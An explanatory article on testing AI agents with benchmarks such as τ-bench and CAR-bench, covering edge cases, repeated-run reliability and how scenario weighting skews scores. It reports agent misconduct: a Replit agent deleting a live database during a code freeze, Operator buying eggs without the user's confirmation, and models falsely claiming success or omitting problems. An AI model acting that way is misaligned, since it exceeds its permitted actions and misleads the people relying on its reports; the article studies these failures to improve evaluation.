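# Testing AI agents on ordinary and unusual cases, and measuring their reliability across repeated runs

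## What does an agent benchmark measure, and what counts as a happy path or an edge case?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. The score is usually the share of attempts that succeeded. Developers use it to choose between models and to judge whether an agent is ready for customers.

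An agent's benchmark score depends on which situations the benchmark's designers wrote tasks about. It also depends on luck, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. An agent is reliable when it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and different kinds of situations.

### One airline task from start to finish

The parts of a benchmark are easy to see in τ-bench (read "tau-bench", for tool, agent and user), which tests customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools for working with the airline's database, six of which change it. The authors worked at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents.

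A task is one benchmark item: a starting state, a request and a rule for judging the result. In Yao and colleagues' example airline task, the starting state includes reservation JK9O19, a basic economy ticket booked at 18:00 on 14 May 2024. The simulated time is 15:00 the next day. A second language model plays the customer and makes the request. Its written instructions, hidden from the agent, are to ask for a flight to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and to accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible. The agent instead has a policy document, which forbids any change to a basic economy ticket and forbids cancelling it more than 24 hours after booking.

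A run is one complete attempt by the agent at the task. Here the customer asks for the change, and the agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket that is 21 hours old. It explains that it cannot change the flight but can cancel it and book another. The customer tells it to just cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the reservation's status to "cancelled". A run ends when the model playing the customer outputs a stop marker. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results.

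The software around the model is the scaffold: the prompts, the tool definitions, the memory, and the loop that feeds each tool result back to the model. Leaderboards tend to list model names, which makes the scaffold easy to forget. But a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the scaffold working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. (Anthropic's own words for run, trajectory and scaffold are "trial", "transcript" and "harness".)

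The last part is the grader, the program, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded. In τ-bench, the grader is a short program that compares the final database with the one that results from the changes the annotators judged correct. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a price. A run that passes both checks scores 1, and any other run scores 0. The agent can word its messages freely and look up as much as it likes, but if it tells a customer that a flight is booked when the reservation doesn't exist, the run scores 0.

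Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct end state does not prove correct conduct, since an agent might act without first getting the confirmation that the policy requires. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check each trajectory on six points, including whether the agent obeyed the policy and whether it described the policy accurately. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one check. When these runs were excluded, the success rate on the airline tasks fell from 60% to 44% for GPT-5 and from 40% to 9% for Mistral-Large-3. The test is strict, since a single misquoted rule disqualifies a run, and GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as the other models'. However, the researchers read all 131 of the flagged airline successes themselves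 and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts. A success on τ-bench therefore shows that the database ended in the right state, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent got there.

### τ-bench and its successors

The original benchmark dates from June 2024. Its successor, τ²-bench, followed in June 2025 and added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also use tools. The current version, τ³-bench, was released in March 2026. EvalScope's *τ³-bench*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, lists 375 text tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 each for retail and telecom, and 97 for a new banking domain. In the banking tasks, the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the release announcement, reports that the best model at the time, GPT-5.2, scored about 25% on these tasks, and only 40% when it was given exactly the right documents. The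 release also added tests of spoken conversation, with noise, accents and interruptions.

The older domains leave less room for improvement. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of evaluation results, lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the best models. Scores from different versions are also hard to compare, because τ³-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, many of which had errors or ambiguities. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, built on the corrected tasks and translated the benchmark into five languages used in Southeast Asia. Average success across three models fell from 62% in English to 51% when the whole task environment was in one of those languages.

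### Happy paths and edge cases

The terms "happy path" and "edge case" come from software testing. The happy path is the route through a program in which the user enters valid data, every service responds and nothing raises an error. "Edge case" reflects the habit of testing values at the limits of what a program accepts, where programmers often mistakenly write "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". If a form takes ages from 18 to 99, a tester will want to try 17, 18, 99 and 100 as well as 40.

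For an agent, a happy path is a case in which the request is clear and permitted, the tools work, and the expected steps lead to success. An edge case is one at or beyond the limits of normal operation. For example, the request may break a rule, the instructions may be ambiguous, data may be missing, or a tool may fail.

The airline's cancellation rule shows how little can be learned from a customer's request alone. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) quotes the τ²-bench version, which lets the agent cancel a flight if any one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, it is a business flight, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool doesn't check these conditions, so it will cancel a reservation that doesn't qualify if the agent calls it. Suppose a customer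 writes only "please cancel my booking". Unless otherwise noted in the table, the ticket is in economy, it has no insurance and the flight is running as planned.

| What the agent finds | Right response | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Booked 21 hours ago | Cancel | Happy path |
| Business class, booked last month | Cancel | Happy path |
| Booked three days ago | Refuse | Edge case: forbidden request |
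| Booked three days ago, insured | Ask for the reason first | Edge case: missing information |
| Booked exactly 24 hours ago | The policy does not settle it | Edge case: boundary of a rule |
| The reservation lookup returns an error | Retry or hand over to staff, and cancel nothing yet | Edge case: failing tool |

An agent that relies only on the customer's words will treat all six rows the same way. A single conversation can also contain both kinds of case. In the task about reservation JK9O19, the customer first asks for a change the policy forbids and then for a cancellation it allows.

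The task that EvalScope prints in full belongs in the third row. A customer named Emma Kim wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3 and admits that more than 24 hours may have passed since she booked. If the agent refuses, she is instructed to say that someone told her she didn't need insurance. The agent should refuse, so the list of expected database changes is empty. The task also states this in writing, but the score depends only on the database and a list of facts to communicate, which is also empty. An agent that misdescribed the policy to her but left the database unchanged would pass.

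Edge cases need not be rare. Customers whose tickets clearly qualify for cancellation may cancel on the website, so forbidden requests could make up a substantial share of those an agent receives.

Edge cases are also different from hard tasks. A passenger who wants two changes at once, paid for by several methods, with a baggage allowance that depends on membership tier and cabin, is making an ordinary request, but many agents will get it wrong. Emma Kim's request is an edge case, yet it takes only a lookup and a refusal. Difficulty depends on the agent and decreases as models improve, but a tester can use the policy and the database to work out whether a request breaks the rules before any agent has attempted it.

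Cao offers some evidence that the two differ in practice. Seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench depend on points that the policy leaves open. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on those seven and 64.5% of its runs on the rest, while the success rates of the two weaker models were each only about five percentage points lower on the seven. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should have dropped the least. That seems reasonable, but seven tasks with four runs per model is a small sample, and the model with the highest score also had the most room to drop.

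Edge cases can arise from honest mistakes, such as a customer misremembering when she booked, but in a deliberate attack somebody is trying to make the agent misbehave, for example by planting instructions in a web page it will read. This difference affects how to interpret an average score. An airline can estimate from its records how often customers ask for forbidden cancellations, but an attacker who finds a trick that works will keep using it, so an agent that resists 95% of attacks may still be easy to exploit. Some benchmarks focus on attacks, such as AgentHarm for harmful requests and AgentDojo for planted instructions. Others mix attacks with other cases. Emma Kim's remark about insurance is a mild attempt to persuade the agent, and τ³-bench averages her task into the same airline score as the ordinary ones.

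### Two kinds of sampling

Two runs of the same task can end differently. In τ-bench, the customer's instructions are the same every time and the database tools are deterministic, so the variation comes from the language models playing the agent and the customer, whose output is partly random. Each task t has a success probability p_t, the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent attempted the task over and over under the same conditions. Testers can't observe p_t directly, so they estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of successes in n runs.

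Cao and colleagues report that GPT-5, run four times on each of the 50 airline tasks, succeeded at least once on 74% of them and all four times on 44%. That means it always succeeded on 22 tasks, never succeeded on 13, and had mixed results on 15. For Mistral-Large-3, the corresponding counts are 9, 19 and 22. One run per task would have hidden this variation, because each mixed task would have counted as either a success or a failure. Even four runs give only a rough idea of p_t, since an agent with a p_t of 0.8 has about a 41% chance of succeeding in all four.

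A benchmark score is the average, over all the tasks, of c/n, the fraction of runs that succeed. It depends on which tasks the designers picked from all the situations an agent could meet, and on which runs the testers observed out of all those that could have followed from the same start. Adding more runs per task does not make up for having too few tasks, or vice versa.

An agent that cancels every booking on request has a p_t of 1 for every permitted cancellation and 0 for every forbidden one. On a benchmark of 50 permitted cancellations, it will score 100% whether each task is run once or a thousand times. More runs bring the score closer to the average p_t of those 50 tasks, but they add no information about situations the benchmark leaves out.

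Now suppose the benchmark has thousands of well-chosen tasks and runs each one once. One agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Another has a p_t of 0.5 on every task. Both will score about 50%, however many tasks the designers add. An airline could learn which requests the first agent fails on and send those to its staff, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which is equally likely to fail on any request. Running each task several times reveals this difference, which is the reason for pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With k = 4, the first agent still scores 50% and the second scores about 6%.

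Repeated runs of one task come close to a random sample, because nobody chooses how they turn out, but people choose the tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, preferring a small set of good tasks to a large set, and did not draw them from a real airline's records. A score of 60% on the airline tasks is an average over 50 situations that the designers thought worth including. The designers also chose what proportion of those situations involved forbidden requests.

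## Why does a benchmark of typical tasks mislead?

The proportion of ordinary requests to edge cases in a benchmark goes straight into the score. A scenario class is a group of tasks that share a condition, such as "ordinary", "must refuse" or "tool fails". If w_c is the share of tasks in class c, and s_c is the agent's average success rate on those tasks, then the overall score is

S = w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … = Σ w_c·s_c

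where the weights add up to 1. A class that makes up 5% of the tasks can lower the score by at most five percentage points, even if the agent fails every task in it.

### Two agents and the cost of their failures

Suppose an airline tests two agents on the same 1,000 requests, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are edge cases. An ordinary failure costs the airline $5, because an employee has to finish the job. An edge-case failure costs $500, because the agent refunds a ticket the airline didn't have to refund. These figures are invented.

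| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary requests | 98% | 95% |
| Success on edge cases | 40% | 90% |
| Overall score | 95.1% | 94.75% |
| Expected ordinary failures | 19 | 47.5 |
| Expected edge-case failures | 30 | 5 |
| Expected cost of failures | about $15,100 | about $2,700 |

Agent A would rank above agent B on a leaderboard because of its higher score, even though it costs the airline more than five times as much.

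The cost comparison doesn't depend much on the exact prices. Agent A has 28.5 fewer ordinary failures than B but 25 more edge-case failures, so B is cheaper whenever an edge-case failure costs more than 1.14 times as much as an ordinary one. A's lead in the overall score depends on the small share of edge cases in the benchmark. A is three points ahead on ordinary requests and 50 points behind on edge cases, so it loses the lead once edge cases exceed 3/53, or about 5.7%, of the tasks. With 60 edge cases in the thousand tasks instead of 50, B would have come first.

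In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as deleting someone's files. They borrow a formula from safety engineering that defines risk as the probability that an agent breaks a constraint, multiplied by the average severity when it does. Their scale gives a minor violation a severity of 0.25 and a serious one 1, so an agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its runs has the same risk, 0.01, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

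That scale is too narrow. It counts one serious violation as much as four minor ones, whereas in the airline example one edge-case failure is as bad as a hundred ordinary failures. Even on a better scale, a risk of 0.01 looks reassuringly small when averaged with other measures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it separately, because they worry about an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

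### Why ordinary tasks can't detect a missing check

An agent that cancels every booking on request and one that first checks whether the ticket qualifies will both pass every test in which cancellation is allowed. The check changes the outcome only when the ticket doesn't qualify. Adding more ordinary tasks doesn't help tell the agents apart, because both will pass those too.

A benchmark of ordinary tasks can even give a higher score to the agent that never checks. With every lookup, an agent might misread a date or turn away a customer who qualifies. Such errors could explain Agent B's three-point deficit on ordinary requests. If a developer adjusts an agent to raise its score on such a benchmark, removing the checks may look like an improvement.

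A grader that checks the trajectory as well as the database would detect an agent that skipped looking up the fare rules. But an agent might look up the rules and then cancel regardless of what it finds. To learn whether what the agent finds affects what it does, a tester needs some requests that the agent should refuse.

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem inside each task, because the grader runs the agent's program on a limited set of inputs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined KernelBench, in which agents write code for graphics processors. Its grader feeds the code random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. Code that would break on other shapes still passes, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the measured rate of correct code by about 31 percentage points.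 They also point to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for fixing real software bugs, where the tests for some tasks miss important edge cases. According to earlier work they cite, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

### The agent that does nothing

If a benchmark contained only requests that the agent should refuse, the agent could get a perfect score by never doing anything.

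Zhu and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in practice. On the original τ-bench, they tested an agent that returns only empty responses, never calling a tool or writing to the customer. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could read the policy and use all the tools, passed 35%.

In the tasks it passed, as in Emma Kim's, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged. In the retail part of the benchmark, only 6% of the tasks are graded this way, so the same empty agent scores 6% there.

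A proper refusal involves finding the reservation, applying the rule and explaining the decision to the customer, and the empty agent does none of this. Zhu and colleagues call the problem a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. They found a similar problem in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The right answer to some of its tasks is "N/A", and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply.

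Newer models score well above GPT-4o, but the 38% depends on the tasks and the grader, so it is still a useful floor for judging scores on the original airline tasks. Mistral-Large-3's 40% in the study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas looks less impressive beside that floor. The model may still have succeeded on many of the tasks that require action and failed on many of those that require refusal, but we can't tell from the average alone.

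Changing the mix of tasks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a share r of the tasks are forbidden requests and the rest are permitted. An agent that does nothing scores r, and an agent that carries out every request perfectly, without checking whether it is allowed, scores 1 − r. At least one of these useless agents will score 50% or more, whatever the value of r.

Scoring forbidden and permitted requests separately makes both failures easy to see. An agent that does nothing gets 100% on forbidden requests and 0% on permitted ones, and an agent that always complies gets the reverse. It also helps to publish the scores of these trivial agents next to those of real agents, in line with Zhu and colleagues' advice to report baselines.

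As with refusals, the right first move is to leave the booking alone when the customer hasn't given a reason for cancelling or the reservation lookup returns an error. A benchmark made up only of edge cases would therefore measure caution more than competence. The next section covers how real agents perform on edge cases.

### Failures in deployed systems

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a trial by the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands after some queries came back empty.

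Changing a database is a normal part of a coding agent's work, but the freeze prohibited it. The empty query results added a second unusual condition, missing data. A test of only ordinary coding requests would have included neither condition.

The incident was less destructive than it first appeared, because Lemkin was able to restore the data after the agent told him he couldn't. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that backups existed and users could restore a project with one click, and it dismisses the affair as a social media storm. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts. The agent's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence too, since a language model can give a plausible reason whether or not it is true. But Masad confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live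 ones, a safeguard that doesn't rely on the agent obeying an instruction.

In early 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Fowler describes this as a simple research request, but Operator ordered the eggs. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* reports that the order cost $31.43 and bypassed a safeguard requiring the user's confirmation.

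OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Operator*, reported that Operator had achieved the best results to date on WebArena and WebVoyager, two tests of using websites. But an agent can be very good at completing tasks on websites and still fail to stop when the user only wants information. An agent that always proceeds to the checkout will pass when the user asks it to order eggs, but the same behavior is a failure when the user only wants to know the price.

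OpenAI's reply also suggests that Operator may behave differently from one run to the next. The company told The Washington Post in a statement that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". If the agent usually asks before buying, a tester who runs the eggs task once will probably see it behave correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues cite both incidents as signs of a gap between benchmark results and real-world outcomes. That is fair, but a single incident isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because reports of a deleted database don't include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

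Waymo's driverless cars are a useful comparison because the company publishes both its crashes and its mileage. The cars aren't language models calling tools, so they aren't agents in the sense used here, but the measurement problem is much the same. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the areas where it operates. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles also found a lower rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

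On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from driving on freeways without a human driver. Six days earlier, three had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

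Waymo already knew that construction zones were a problem. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported a June recall after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway work zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May, made changes, and gradually resumed service from late July, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. By the end of November, it had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it did so because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

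The 82% figure doesn't conflict with the freeway ban, although news reports presented the two as if they did. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles to include them. The figures also stop in June, and they count only crashes, so a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything would not affect them even if freeways were included. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than human drivers on city streets, while the regulator is right that they can't yet be trusted near roadworks on a freeway. Checking whether the changes made after May had worked would have required results specifically for freeway construction closures.

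### The case for a representative sample

A statistician might object that the problem is easier than this suggests. An airline that wants to know how well an agent will do with its customers can test it on requests drawn at random from the airline's own records. Edge cases will then appear about as often as they do in real life, and weighting them more heavily would produce a score that doesn't reflect the requests the airline actually gets.

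This is correct as a claim about average performance. Unlike a set of hand-written tasks, a random sample of real requests has an expected score equal to the agent's true success rate on that traffic, and nobody has to define scenario classes or estimate how common they are. The sample can also contain situations no designer would have thought of.

Waymo makes a version of this argument for its cars. It points out that they drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. If the cars couldn't handle many of these situations, their crash rate would not be so low. The argument is strong for hazards that are fairly common and cause crashes.

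A random sample of requests has to be very large to test an agent well on edge cases, and agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. If 5% of an airline's requests are edge cases, a random sample of 50 requests will contain two or three on average and has about an 8% chance of containing none. If the sample contains two, an agent that succeeds on only 40% of edge cases would still pass both 16% of the time. The 5% also includes different kinds of edge cases, such as forbidden requests, missing data and failing tools, and each kind is rarer than the group as a whole. A condition that affects one request in a thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

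Waymo doesn't report a separate comparison for fatal crashes, which are among the rarest and worst outcomes, because even 271 million miles are not enough to show a statistically significant difference.

The other difficulty is that success rates don't measure what failures cost, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. With a million randomly chosen requests, the airline would know the agents' success rates very precisely, and agent A would still lead by 95.1% to 94.75%. Agent A does succeed more often, but to decide which agent to deploy, the airline also needs to know which requests failed so that it can estimate what those failures will cost.

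The airline can test the classes separately and still calculate a realistic average. Suppose it tests each agent on 100 ordinary requests and 100 edge cases, and both agents have the same success rates as before. The raw averages are 69% for A and 92.5% for B, but they are unrealistic because half the test cases are edge cases, while only 5% of customers present them. Giving the ordinary score a weight of 0.95 and the edge-case score a weight of 0.05 produces the realistic averages of 95.1% for A and 94.75% for B.

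The airline can also change the weights without running the agents again. If a storm disrupts flights and edge cases rise to 15% of requests, A's expected success rate falls to 89.3% and B's to 94.25%. The airline can't calculate this from the overall score alone, because an agent that succeeds on 95.1% of requests in each class would have the same overall score as A, but the storm would barely affect it.

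Waymo uses this kind of reweighting to make its comparison with human drivers fair. Crash rates vary within a city, and Waymo's cars spend more time in some areas than others, so it weights the human crash rate in each area by the number of miles its own cars drive there. Crashes are also more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data come only as annual averages.

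An airline would face the same limit. To reweight its results, it has to know what share of its requests fall into each class, and staff may have to read and label a sample of past conversations to find out. The test tasks in each class also need to resemble the real requests. If every customer who asks for a forbidden cancellation in the test is polite and accepts the first refusal, the score for that class will be too high for an airline whose customers argue.

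A random sample of real requests is therefore still worth collecting. The airline can use it to estimate the weights and to find kinds of request that the designers left out. A later section on sample size covers how many runs each class needs.

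## How do agents perform when a task leaves the happy path?

Several benchmarks from 2026 include both ordinary and unusual cases. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for example, has 398 standard scenarios and 182 with complications such as partial data. CAR-bench, a test of voice assistants for cars, gives the clearest comparison because it scores each scenario class separately and repeats every task.

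*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) places an agent in a simulated car, where a second language model plays the driver, as one plays the customer in τ-bench. The agent has 58 tools for navigation, charging, email, weather and the car's equipment. It must follow 19 policies, such as never switching on the high beams while the fog lights are on.

### One request in three versions

On the project's website, Kirmayr and colleagues illustrate the differences between the three scenario classes with a request to open the sunroof. One policy allows the sunroof to open only if the sunshade is fully open. Another requires the agent to check the weather first and get the driver's confirmation if it is raining.

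In the base task, the driver asks the agent to open the sunroof halfway, and the agent has everything it needs. It should check the weather, open the sunshade and then open the sunroof to 50%.

In the second version, the benchmark removes the tool that opens the sunshade. The agent can no longer open the sunroof without breaking a policy, so it should tell the driver that it can't. Other tasks in this class remove one of a tool's settings or blank out part of a result. Kirmayr and colleagues call these "hallucination tasks", but "missing-capability tasks" is a plainer description.

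The third version is an ambiguous task (the paper's term is "disambiguation"). The driver doesn't say how far to open the sunroof, so the agent should look up and use the driver's stored preference of 50%. The agent should ask the driver only if the policies, the preferences and the state of the car still leave more than one option. An unnecessary question counts as a failure, so an agent can't pass by asking about everything.

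An airline agent faces the same choice when a customer with two reservations writes "please cancel my booking". If one of the flights has departed, the agent can work out which booking the customer means. If neither has departed, it has to ask.

### Lower success or less repeatable success?

The paper reports results for 12 models on 100 base tasks, 90 missing-capability tasks and 50 ambiguous tasks. It gives both pass^3 and the more lenient pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three runs succeeds. The table shows pass@3 and then pass^3, in percent.

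| Model | Base | Missing capability | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 / 80 | 71 / 48 | 68 / 46 |
| GPT-5 | 88 / 66 | 82 / 60 | 68 / 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 / 61 | 81 / 57 | 70 / 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 / 67 | 74 / 52 | 66 / 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 80 / 59 | 75 / 41 | 52 / 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 / 57 | 45 / 31 | 46 / 22 |
| Average of all 12 models | 74 / 55 | 65 / 40 | 51 / 28 |

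The unusual cases clearly lower the success rate. On about half of the ambiguous tasks, the average model failed all three times.

The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 also widens, but by less, from an average of 19 points on base tasks to 25 on missing-capability tasks and 23 on ambiguous ones. These averages understate the change because a model that rarely succeeds can't have a large gap. The weakest model, xLAM-2-32B, has a gap of only four points on ambiguous tasks because it solved 16% of them at least once. For the five strongest models, the average gap grows from 20 points on base tasks to 28 on ambiguous ones.

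Across the 12 models, a model that solved a base task at least once solved it every time in 75% of cases. The figure was 61% for missing-capability tasks and 55% for ambiguous ones. Edge cases therefore add tasks on which an agent always fails and also make its successes harder to repeat.

Models differ in which edge cases they handle poorly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are one point apart in single-run success on base tasks, but GPT-5 is 11 points ahead when a capability is missing and 10 points behind when the request is ambiguous. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 74% of single runs on both base and missing-capability tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best base-task score, 84%, but succeeded in only 59% of single runs on missing-capability tasks.

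The classes are graded differently, so small differences between their scores are hard to interpret. For base and ambiguous tasks, the grader compares the state of the car with the expected state after every turn. A wrong action fails the run even if the agent later reverses it, because a window that opens unexpectedly could distract the driver. Missing-capability tasks have no correct end state, so the result depends largely on whether the model playing the driver judges that the agent admitted the problem.

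The model that plays the driver also makes mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues read all of GPT-5's failed runs across five trials and found that the simulated driver's errors alone lowered pass^5 by six points on base tasks, nine on missing-capability tasks and eight on ambiguous tasks. GPT-5's true scores are therefore somewhat higher than reported. But because these errors lowered scores by similar amounts in each class of task, they can't explain much of GPT-5's 30-point drop in pass^3 between base and ambiguous tasks.

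### Acting too early and making things up

The most common failure was acting before gathering the necessary information. In one run, the driver says "Turn on the fan" without giving a level. GPT-5 looks up the driver's preferences, finds none, and sets the fan to level 1. The policy requires it to ask in this situation and explicitly forbids a best guess. Kirmayr and colleagues found that premature actions like this accounted for about 90% of the GPT-5 failures they analysed on ambiguous tasks and about 80% of its persistent failures on base tasks.

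The policy on ambiguity has six levels of priority, from strict rules down to asking the driver. An agent that skips a level can fail even if its guess is sensible, so scores on ambiguous tasks partly measure how well an agent follows an elaborate procedure. Many drivers would be happy with level 1, but a carmaker might have good reasons for requiring all six. Guessing would also be harmful at an airline, where the agent could cancel the wrong one of two bookings.

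The typical failure on missing-capability tasks was fabrication. In one run of the sunroof task, GPT-4.1 had no tool for the sunshade. It opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver, "The sunshade is now fully open". False claims of success like this one made up about 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures analysed on these tasks.

GPT-5 more often failed to mention a problem than invented a success. When a driver asks for air conditioning, the agent has to close every window more than 20% open. In one run, the position of a rear window was listed as "unknown". GPT-5 closed the driver's window, told the driver that the air conditioning was on, and never mentioned the rear window. About 70% of its analysed failures in this class involved this kind of omission. A driver is much less likely to notice an omission than a false statement about the sunshade.

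Kirmayr and colleagues argue that training rewards models for plausible, complete answers and so teaches them to put finishing a request ahead of obeying the rules. This explanation fits the failures, but they didn't test it by varying the training. They also found that GPT-5 checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some runs but not in others, so it was evidently able to follow the policy but did so inconsistently.

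### Did later systems close the gap?

Most of the models in the original study date from 2025. In summer 2026, teams competed to build better agents for CAR-bench, which by then had 254 public tasks. The organisers scored the agents on 30 hidden tasks, with three runs per task.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the model's instructions without changing the model itself. After each round of tests, a language model compared successful and failed runs and rewrote a collection of short guides that the agent consults when relevant. In one ambiguous task, the driver asks for the headlights. Without the guides, GPT-5.5 immediately switched on the low beams. With them, it checked the lights first, found the low beams already on, and asked whether the driver wanted the high beams.

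*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) moved many of the rules from the instructions into the tools. The agent writes a short program that calls the tools, and the tools enforce any rule that doesn't require judgement. If the program tries to use a value that came back as "unknown", it stops and the agent reports that the information is missing.

A third system, AgentGuardUtil, reviews each proposed action before it takes effect. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026), a language model translates the policy into rules that ordinary code can check. If the agent proposes switching on the air conditioning while a window is open, the code works out which windows the agent still has to close and sends the plan back.

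The table shows pass^3 for each class.

| System | Tasks | Base | Missing capability | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | Public | 67% | 73% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 with TRACE | Public | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b with Policy as Code | Public | 78% | 96% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with AgentGuardUtil | Hidden | 50% | 70% | 40% |

The first row suggests that newer models had improved mainly on tasks with a missing capability. GPT-5 scored 66%, 60% and 36% in the original study, so GPT-5.5 did much better in that class but only slightly better on ambiguous requests. The comparison is approximate because the public set had since grown by 14 tasks.

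On the public tasks, TRACE nearly eliminated the differences between classes, while Policy as Code scored lowest on the ordinary tasks. But Wu and colleagues wrote their guides using the same public tasks they report scores on, and Matveev also used public tasks during development. On the hidden tasks, TRACE with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass^3 of 70%, compared with an overall public score of about 95%. Policy as Code with gpt-oss-120b had 60%, compared with about 87%.

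The hidden tasks are harder, which explains part of the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol without TRACE scored only 50% on them, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 60% on the public set. TRACE still added 20 points on these unseen tasks, so its guides contain more than memorised answers. However, the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 narrowed only from 17 points to 13 on the hidden tasks, compared with 28 to 4 on the public ones.

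AgentGuardUtil is the only entry in the table with separate results for each class on hidden tasks. It solved eight of the ten ambiguous tasks at least once but only four every time. It solved six of the ten base tasks at least once and five every time. With ten tasks in each class, one task moves the score by ten points, but the pattern resembles that of the stronger models in the original study. There is evidence that developers can close the gap between classes on tasks they have studied, but nobody has yet shown that it stays closed on new ones.

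Bouchekir and colleagues give a good explanation of why ambiguity is hard to repair this way. Code can check whether a tool exists, or whether the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but it can't easily determine whether the agent should have asked. They leave that decision to a language model, which is sometimes wrong.

Fixed rules in code can still make success more repeatable. In the part of the competition limited to gpt-oss models, Matveev's system and the runner-up each succeeded in 57 of their 90 hidden runs. Matveev's system solved 18 tasks in all three runs, compared with 15 for the runner-up, although the runner-up solved more tasks at least once. When Matveev replaced gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.5, the number of tasks solved at least once rose from 20 to 23, but the number solved every time stayed at 18.

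### Leaving information out of the same task

CAR-bench's class averages come from different sets of tasks, so some of the difference between them might reflect how hard those tasks are. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using seven versions of each of its 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Six versions make either the goal, the context or the rules ambiguous or leave them out, and the seventh is fully specified.

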